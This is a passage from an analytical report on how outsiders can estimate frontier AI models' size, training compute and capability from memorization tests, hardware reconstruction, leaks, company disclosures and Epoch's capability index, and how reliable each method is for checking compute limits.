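Companies train on different data, so a model may know an obscure museum because its developer collected more web pages about museums, not because the model is larger. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by testing models on texts that practically every developer has used. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Even well-known books contain many sentences that few people could complete from memory, and larger models complete more of them.

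Nikolić tested each model by giving it fragments of 4 to 24 words and asking for the next word. The test used 100 fragments at each of six lengths from every text, and Nikolić asked about each fragment in five phrasings. Four obscure recent texts served as a baseline to separate memory from a general ability to guess the next word. This produced 444 accuracy figures for each model, which Nikolić used in two ways.

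One method was to compress the 444 figures into a single index and fit a curve relating that index to model size, using 19 dense open models (those that use all their parameters on every token). The fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the model's true size, so half the estimate serves as a minimum.

The other was a pairwise test of which of two models is larger. For each text, it takes the average difference in accuracy between them. If neither model were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore calculates how often assigning random signs to the differences would produce a total at least as large as the observed one. If this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, the more accurate model is classified as larger. Among the dense models, about 91 per cent of these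 classifications were correct. The test can show that one model recalls the texts better, but not that size is the reason.

For a mixture of experts or a closed model, Nikolić reports only a minimum, which is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model it beats. Nikolić checked this method on 16 open mixtures of experts and reports that the minimum never exceeded the true total. The result for WizardLM-2 8x22B is doubtful, though. Its minimum was 151 billion parameters, which is valid only if the model has 8 × 22 = 176 billion. But its experts share some parameters, and Li lists Mixtral 8x22B, the model it was built from, at 141 billion. The other 15 minimums ranged from 11 to 60 per cent of the true size, so no fixed multiplier would turn a minimum into an estimate.

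The results for closed models are far lower than those from rare facts:

| Model | Minimum from famous texts | Revised estimate from rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |

A minimum can be far below an estimate without contradicting it. The difference in the models' order is more troubling, because GPT-4.1 is the largest of the five in one column and joint smallest in the other. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer, and the revised scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. With a one-point penalty, Li's estimate for it falls to 1.2 trillion parameters.

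These minimums give a lower limit on model size, which price and speed cannot. For Opus 4.6, the minimum is 433 billion parameters and the maximum from MIRI's price line is just under 5 trillion, so the true size could be anywhere in a more than tenfold range.

### Beyond the largest open model

Both methods are least reliable for the biggest models, which are most likely to breach a limit. The open models Li fitted the line to included only two sizes above a trillion parameters, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion assumes that the line stays straight well beyond 1.6 trillion. The high R² is weak evidence that it does, because it mostly reflects the difference between small and large models. A line can fit models from 135 million to 300 billion parameters very well and still be wrong by a factor of three at 5 trillion.

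The easier questions also do little to distinguish the highest-scoring models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 95 per cent correctly in each of the first five tiers, so it differs from its competitors mostly in the last two, where it scored 67 and 20 per cent. Open models provide little guidance in those tiers, since their scores in the sixth rose by only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, compared with almost 30 in the fourth. Five extra points on the overall score double the size estimate, so a small advantage on the hardest questions can change it a lot.

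Nikolić's pairwise test avoids extrapolation but can't establish a minimum size above that of the largest dense model available for comparison. The largest had 405 billion parameters, and both models of that size were retrained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have a minimum of 405 billion because they beat every dense model in the comparison. The slightly higher figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the curve, which was extended to twice the size of any model used to fit it. If companies agreed to a limit of 1 trillion total parameters, the pairwise test could not prove a breach until somebody released a dense model at least that large.

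### How training data and distillation bias both methods

A model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data as well as on the model's size. Li found that models tend to recall the founding years of journals better than those of towns with a similar presence on Wikipedia, probably because journals appear in far more texts that also give dates. At a given model size, training on more reference works, or repeating them more often, would raise the score, while training mostly on code and synthetic text would lower it.

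Using famous texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which of the 37 famous texts are easiest to complete, and takes this as evidence that companies' training data contain the texts in similar proportions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But if one company had included all 37 texts twice as often as its competitors, its model would complete more of them correctly, and their order from easiest to hardest would stay the same.

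Distillation could push the estimates either way. A small model trained on a large one's answers might receive obscure facts in a clean, repeated form and retain more of them than it would from web pages. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Flash scored almost as well as the much larger model in its family, though Li's results don't establish the cause. If a small model is trained mainly on a larger one's code and reasoning, its training data might include very little of *Hamlet*, making it look smaller than it is. Querying the small model, like examining its price and speed, doesn't reveal the size of the larger model, which may have used most of the training compute.

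Shared mistakes give some evidence of how models are related. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 per cent of the rare questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of about 2 per cent for models from different companies. The figure was below 10 per cent for each pair of successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model each time, which would matter under a limit on training compute. But each comparison uses only 11 to 48 questions, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to check the results.

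A company can also lower the estimate of its own model's size. When Claude Opus answered without reasoning first, the estimates were 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Nikolić assumes that developers are not trying to hide anything, and accepts that a model trained to forget popular books would look smaller than it is. Developers have legitimate reasons to do both, since refusals prevent false answers and forgetting books avoids copyright claims. A rival therefore could not treat either one as a sign of concealment.

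## From model size to training compute: leaks, disclosures and reconstruction

An exact count of a rival model's active parameters isn't enough to determine its training compute, because a developer can train a model of any size on as many tokens as it likes. By the 6ND rule, pretraining a model with 400 billion active parameters takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP on 80 trillion. Doubling the tokens crosses a limit of 10^26 FLOP without making the model slower or more expensive to run.

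Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are practically the same size, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, which raised the compute from 8.4 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erdil explains that once serving customers makes up much of a company's costs, training a smaller model for longer saves money because each answer costs less to produce.

Analysts who don't know the token count usually assume a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, on the theory that developers choose the mix that gives the best model for their compute. If r is that ratio, then D = rN and the rule becomes:

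C ≈ 6rN²

If the estimate of N is double the true value, the compute estimate is now four times too high. The ratio of tokens to active parameters is also uncertain. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, had assumed a ratio of 120 for Anthropic's Opus models but halved it to 60 in December 2026, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, a ratio of 60 gives 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 120 gives 1.15 × 10^26, so the choice of ratio alone can determine whether the model appears to exceed the limit.

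### Compute that the product doesn't show

The 6ND rule leaves out RL, which made little difference when post-training added only about 1 per cent to pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers found ways to scale up RL for reasoning around September 2024, and could then match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch cited an estimate that RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, but thought this pace could not last much more than another year.

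Nobody outside the companies knows how they now split training compute between pretraining and later training. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project guessed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that the best share for later training was somewhere between 20 and 90 per cent. If pretraining took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a 20 per cent share brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26 and a 90 per cent share to 9.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's public list of models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave no figure for any of them.

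Some training runs never lead to a product. A company may abandon a run that goes badly, or keep a good model for its own use. When Anthropic published its pretraining losses in December 2026, the chart included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. A rival that tested only Anthropic's products would not have known these models existed.

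Distillation can hide even more training compute. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters and was distilled from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, that Meta was still training and had not released. Maverick's pretraining on about 22 trillion tokens comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10^25, about 23 times as much. If Meta had not announced Behemoth, an outsider who reconstructed Maverick's own training perfectly would still have missed 96 per cent of the combined total.

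Unless a developer announces it, outsiders have to guess whether a model was distilled from a larger one. Erdil thought that Anthropic had probably distilled Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. In a January 2025 passage that Epoch quotes, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in its training.

### Two ways to reconstruct a run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two standard calculations for a model whose developer has not published its training compute. If the model's design and the amount of training data are known, an analyst can count the operations, and 6ND is the short form of that count. If the hardware is known instead, the analyst multiplies four quantities:

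C = n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the running time in seconds, p is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Epoch puts u at around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, a model from 2020 that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days or of 2,500 chips for one day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed 30 per cent utilisation:

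C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50 per cent utilisation the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so uncertainty about utilisation alone changes it by less than a factor of two. Guessing the wrong number format can matter more, since an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones and a wrong guess doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch prefers counting operations when it has enough information for both methods, because that doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

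ImageGPT is an easy case because OpenAI disclosed the chip-days. For less certain estimates, Epoch uses 90 per cent ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest range, because the figures for chips and training time come from secondhand reporting. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the range runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Nobody could tell from that range alone whether GPT-4 was above or below a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

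### What company-wide spending can reveal

Outsiders often know more about a company's total computing power than about any one training run. A company can't put more compute into a run than it has paid for, so its total spending sets a maximum. This maximum was somewhat useful when the companies were small, but it is now far too high to help.

Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending assumed that renting an H100 costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At $2 an hour, and at 40 per cent of the chip's 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At the same price per run, the 2023 spending would have paid for about three runs, and the spending in that quarter of 2026 for about 70.

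Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI about 1.7 million. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^26 operations in three days. A company with that much hardware could fit a forbidden training run into its ordinary workload without visibly changing its total compute use.

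Most of the total goes to serving customers and to the many experiments companies run before committing to a big run. "These companies are throwing a lot of total compute at experiments", Epoch's Josh You told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Spending can also rise while training runs get smaller. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but judged that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5.

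AI Futures Project estimated GPT-5's training compute from spending and, if Epoch is right, greatly overestimated it. It expected OpenAI to spend about $2 billion on training the model, which it converted to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and if GPT-5 used no more than that, the forecast was more than 15 times too high. Elsewhere Epoch put the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at roughly $200 million, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the rental price above, which would make the forecast at least seven times too high. OpenAI has never published a figure for either model.

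### The GPT-4 leak

Outsiders often have only secondhand figures for a model's training scale. The best known are for GPT-4, whose size and training data OpenAI declined to publish in March 2023. That July, the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It also reported that the training run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation.

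With these numbers, the first reconstruction gives 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second gives the same total, from 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 34 per cent of their rated speed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the inputs come from one report, and anyone inventing them could have made them consistent.

Better support came from people with their own sources of information. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sold OpenAI its chips, said on stage that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang was promoting hardware for very large models, so a big number suited him, but he was also in a position to know. Statements from the AI company Inflection provided a rough check on compute. Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of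 GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5, the better model, took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. That minimum is about a fifth above Epoch's own figure. However, Inflection may have taken its figure for GPT-4's compute from the same leak.

A leak can also look official when it isn't. In October 2023 a paper by Microsoft researchers on a code-writing model called CodeFusion listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so many readers took this as an accidental disclosure. The researchers then withdrew the paper and explained that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had copied the number from a *Forbes* article. A company checking on a rival would need to trace each number to its source, because further reports of the same rumour add no evidence.

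### What DeepSeek disclosed and left out

DeepSeek published far more about V3, its open-weight model of December 2024, than OpenAI had about GPT-4. It reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The parameter and token counts imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, so the two sets of figures agree if utilisation was about 35 per cent, which is normal.

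DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, and utilisation was about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Someone who knew the hours and the format but not the token count, and assumed the usual 40 per cent, would have estimated 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the figure from counting operations. As with GPT-4, consistent numbers don't prove that the developer reported them honestly. Anyone can check V3's size by downloading it, but the token count and hours come only from DeepSeek.

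The dispute was mostly about money. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's full training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and commentators in January 2025 compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. But DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Both figures can be right because the first covers only a single training run.

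The arithmetic of the V3 run has held up better than outsiders' guesses about the training that followed. AI Futures Project believed that about 20 per cent of the training behind R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came after pretraining. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that this later training had cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of the combined cost of training V3 and R1. Neither figure would include any compute that DeepSeek gained indirectly by training on other companies' outputs. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. DeepSeek denied it but accepted that its web data might contain text generated by OpenAI's models.

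### Figures from executives

Company heads know the truth about their own models but choose what to reveal, for their own reasons. Elon Musk, who promotes xAI partly on the scale of its computing, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. A total parameter count is little help in estimating training compute without the number of active parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI could still estimate Grok 3's training compute relatively precisely, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, because xAI and Musk had also talked about the chips and the training time. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10^26 FLOP.

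At the start of 2025, Amodei had the opposite incentive, to give a low figure, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were nothing extraordinary. In the same essay in which he denied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger teacher, he wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, the rental price used above gives 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores was 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, at the top of that range.

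Anthropic gave a similar hint about Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had described it as one of a new generation of models trained on 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic told him that it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and he published a correction, which Willison (2025) reposted. From that cost, Epoch estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

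### Anthropic's 10^26 disclosure

The best test of outside estimates so far came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 on less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same on X. The company added that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less", and McCandlish later clarified that the totals include RL, according to backslashN.

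Anthropic did not give a total for any individual model or name the exceptions. A model-by-model comparison therefore has to combine this statement with the company's earlier hints:

| Claude model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | What Anthropic has said | How the estimate fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Cost a few tens of millions of dollars | Plausible |
| 3.7 Sonnet | About 10^26 (Mollick) | Below the 10^26 class | Too high |
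| Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | Nothing specific; released in 2025 | Untested |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 3 × 10^26 (Nesov) | Most 2026 models were below 10^26 | Probably at least three times too high |
| Mythos | About 10^27 (Greenblatt) | Nothing specific | Untested |

Nesov does worse than Epoch in this comparison. Epoch's figures for the Sonnet models were all well below 10^26, including 5 × 10^25 for Sonnet 4. Its central estimate for Opus 4 was above 10^26, but it called this speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch also noted in May 2026 that it had little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025, so the disclosure is more a test of whether Epoch was suitably cautious than of whether its estimates were accurate.

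After the disclosure, Nesov concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5 possibly was too. His earlier estimate for the initial training of the Opus 4 series was 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. His new estimate is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The error could therefore have come from the parameter count, the number of tokens per parameter, or both.

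The estimate fell by a factor of four, although the assumed size fell by less than a third. Most of the change comes from the assumed number of tokens, which outsiders can't observe. On the hardware side, Nesov halved the assumed computing power from 50,000 H100s to 25,000 and switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which halved the total again. He also had to assume that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently when serving customers, so that the smaller model would still fit the company's prices and reported profit margins. The new estimate doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's statement, because Nesov chose its assumptions to fit under 10^26.

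The estimates may also be high because analysts worked out how much training a company's hardware allowed and assumed the company had done that much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based his guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos on Anthropic's overall compute, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which found no reliable estimates for recent models. Greenblatt could still be right, since "most" allows for a few much larger models. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

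Anthropic had its own reasons to publish the figures. Since June it had been asking legislators to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and its figures show how many capable models fall below the higher threshold. Anthropic would also benefit from a reputation for efficiency. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that he can't see their data. But the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish accepted that disclosing the figures would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. On balance the statement is credible, but a rival can't check it from the models.

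It is also unclear how much computation a total for one model leaves out. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may owe part of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos. If so, the compute used to train Opus 4.8 itself could be below 10^26, even though the model depends on a run well above that. He also suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI resume pretraining on existing models between releases. If two versions share a pretraining run, adding their full totals would count the shared part twice.

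## What benchmark results reveal about capability and about training scale

Most of the inputs to a compute estimate are hidden, but any customer can run a released model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A rival can use the scores to judge fairly well how capable the model is compared with others. The scores are much weaker evidence of training compute, because a company can raise them in several ways that take little extra training compute.

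### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while its later reasoning models would nearly all get full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have no test in common.

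Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same formula:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here, s is the model's expected score as a fraction, θ is the model's capability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Educational testers use similar formulas to compare students who sat different exams.

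A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer results. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

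Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Suppose a rival's new model scores 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Rearranging the formula gives its capability:

θ = d + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a = 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 ≈ 150

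A score of 59 per cent on WeirdML also gives about 150. Scoring five percentage points higher on each benchmark would raise the ARC-AGI estimate by 1.3 points and the WeirdML estimate by 2.6, so ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, gives the more precise estimate here. Near the top of its range, ARC-AGI is much less precise. Going from 97 to 99 per cent moves the estimate from 162 to 167, and a couple of faulty questions could change a score by that much. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the same problem with a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50 per cent implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 per cent implies 176, give or take 4.

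One number per model predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The scores it predicted poorly often came from specialised models. Claude models tended to do better than predicted at fixing software bugs on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. A model trained narrowly for one dangerous skill could therefore get an unremarkable overall score.

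### How precise the capability estimate is

Epoch AI's scores have wide margins of error. As of 1 September 2026, it put Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90 per cent interval of 158.9 to 164.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with an interval of 158.7 to 164.4. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so an error of three points corresponds to about two and a half months of progress. The intervals are much wider for older and weaker models. For LLaMA-7B, from 2023, the interval is 86 to 103.

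*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch changed its calculation of these intervals in November. The new method starts with almost no assumptions about how capable any model is. It draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, favouring those that fit the observed scores well. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its interval covers the middle 90 per cent of the values. The share of draws in which one model scores above another gives the probability that it is more capable.

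That probability is useful for comparing rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72 per cent chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

These intervals don't cover every source of error. The formula can't produce a perfect score at any finite capability, so Epoch treats 100 per cent as 99.9 per cent. The index is sensitive to that choice, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Taken on its own, a perfect score on ARC-AGI would imply a capability of 178, or 189 if Epoch treated it as 99.99 per cent instead. The effect on the full index should be much smaller, because the index combines many benchmarks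 and allows for noise. But the effect matters most for the strongest models, which are the ones a limit would target.

A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. An earlier version put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but two companies arguing over a limit would want to agree on a version of the index first.

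### What can make a score misleading

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Developers can also inflate estimates of a model's capability by training towards the kinds of problems a benchmark contains or publishing only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that optimising for benchmarks can lead Epoch to overestimate some models. To reduce the effect of selective reporting, Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards. A rival can do the same, and can protect against contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private.

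Faulty questions, by contrast, lower scores. If the answer key is wrong on 5 per cent of a benchmark, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95 per cent. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch was starting to audit benchmarks.

Poor elicitation also makes a model look weaker. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model through a task step by step. Epoch AI and a team at Google DeepMind showed that OpenAI's o3 did considerably better with tools, and gave Anthropic's Claude Code as an example of a scaffold that makes the underlying model a far better programmer. A competitor testing a model in the week of its release will probably underestimate it, because the competitor doesn't know the model's quirks as the developer does and hasn't had months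 to find a good setup.

Extra computation at answering time raises the score. A reasoning model can write a long chain of thought before it answers, and users can often choose how long. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, generated 275 million tokens on the site's set of tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models. Each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The score reflects what the model can do at that setting, but it overstates the model's lead over a competitor that used a quarter as many tokens. It also inflates any estimate of training compute, because none of this computation is training.

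When a developer withholds features from a model's public version, estimates based on that version are biased downwards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An outsider who tests Fable on hacking tasks is likely to measure the safeguards as much as the model's ability. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would need accurate results in both cybersecurity and biology.

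Companies now have commercial reasons to make their models look strong. Under a capability limit, a company close to the limit would have reason to make its model look weak, by restricting its tools, shortening its reasoning or adding refusals. A score above the limit would then be strong evidence that the model exceeded it, provided the questions were new to the model, but a score below the limit would be weaker evidence of compliance, since the model might do better under other conditions.

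Even an accurate index score may not measure the capability an agreement is meant to limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a limit were meant to slow automated AI research, a test of research work would be more relevant than a general average.

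### From capability back to training compute

Ho and colleagues also estimated how capability depends on training compute. Their formula is:

θ = k ln(C) + b

C is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models trained in much the same way at different scales, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. The average was k = 0.168, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

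e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. Doubling training compute adds 0.168 × ln(2) ≈ 0.12 units, or about 2.8 ECI points, which is roughly the margin of error for one frontier model. Even a rival that knew exactly how good a company's algorithms were would struggle to tell from the score that the company had used twice the permitted compute.

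And rivals don't know how good the algorithms are. Suppose that a year ago it took 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same score now takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold, and the choice matters more the older the comparison is:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after six months (FLOP) | After one year | After two years |
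|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest after one year and 400 times the lowest after two. These differences come only from the rate of improvement and don't include error in the capability score.

The rates vary so much partly because nobody knows k well. A lower k means that a given increase in compute adds less capability, so more of the observed progress must have come from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated a fourfold improvement a year using LLaMA 2, where k was 0.20, and a twentyfold improvement using LLaMA 3.1, where k was 0.12. They were suspicious of the second result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including the statistical error within each family, their estimates ranged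 from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

The answer also depends on which models an analyst follows. The sixfold figure comes from the most capable models at each date. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficiently trained models instead, the central estimate was ninefold. They left out distilled models, and including them would probably make progress look faster. An analysis of pretraining alone leaves out gains from better RL, so it will tend to give a lower rate than one that compares finished models. The rate may also differ between small and large training runs, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

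Using these rates to check a rival is also somewhat circular, because calculating b requires each model's training compute, which for closed models is usually an outsider's estimate. Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests these estimates have often been too high. If so, companies have been getting more capability from each operation than the calculation assumes, and the true rate for recent models could be higher.

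An industry-wide rate is a poor guide to any one company's training compute. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 appeared less than three months apart in early 2025, and Epoch AI gives them nearly the same score on its index, 139.7 and 139.1. Going by DeepSeek's published figures, R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the pretraining of V3. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26, about 130 times as much. If both companies had agreed to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, their scores would not have shown that Grok 3 was far above it and R1 far below.

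### What RL does to the relationship

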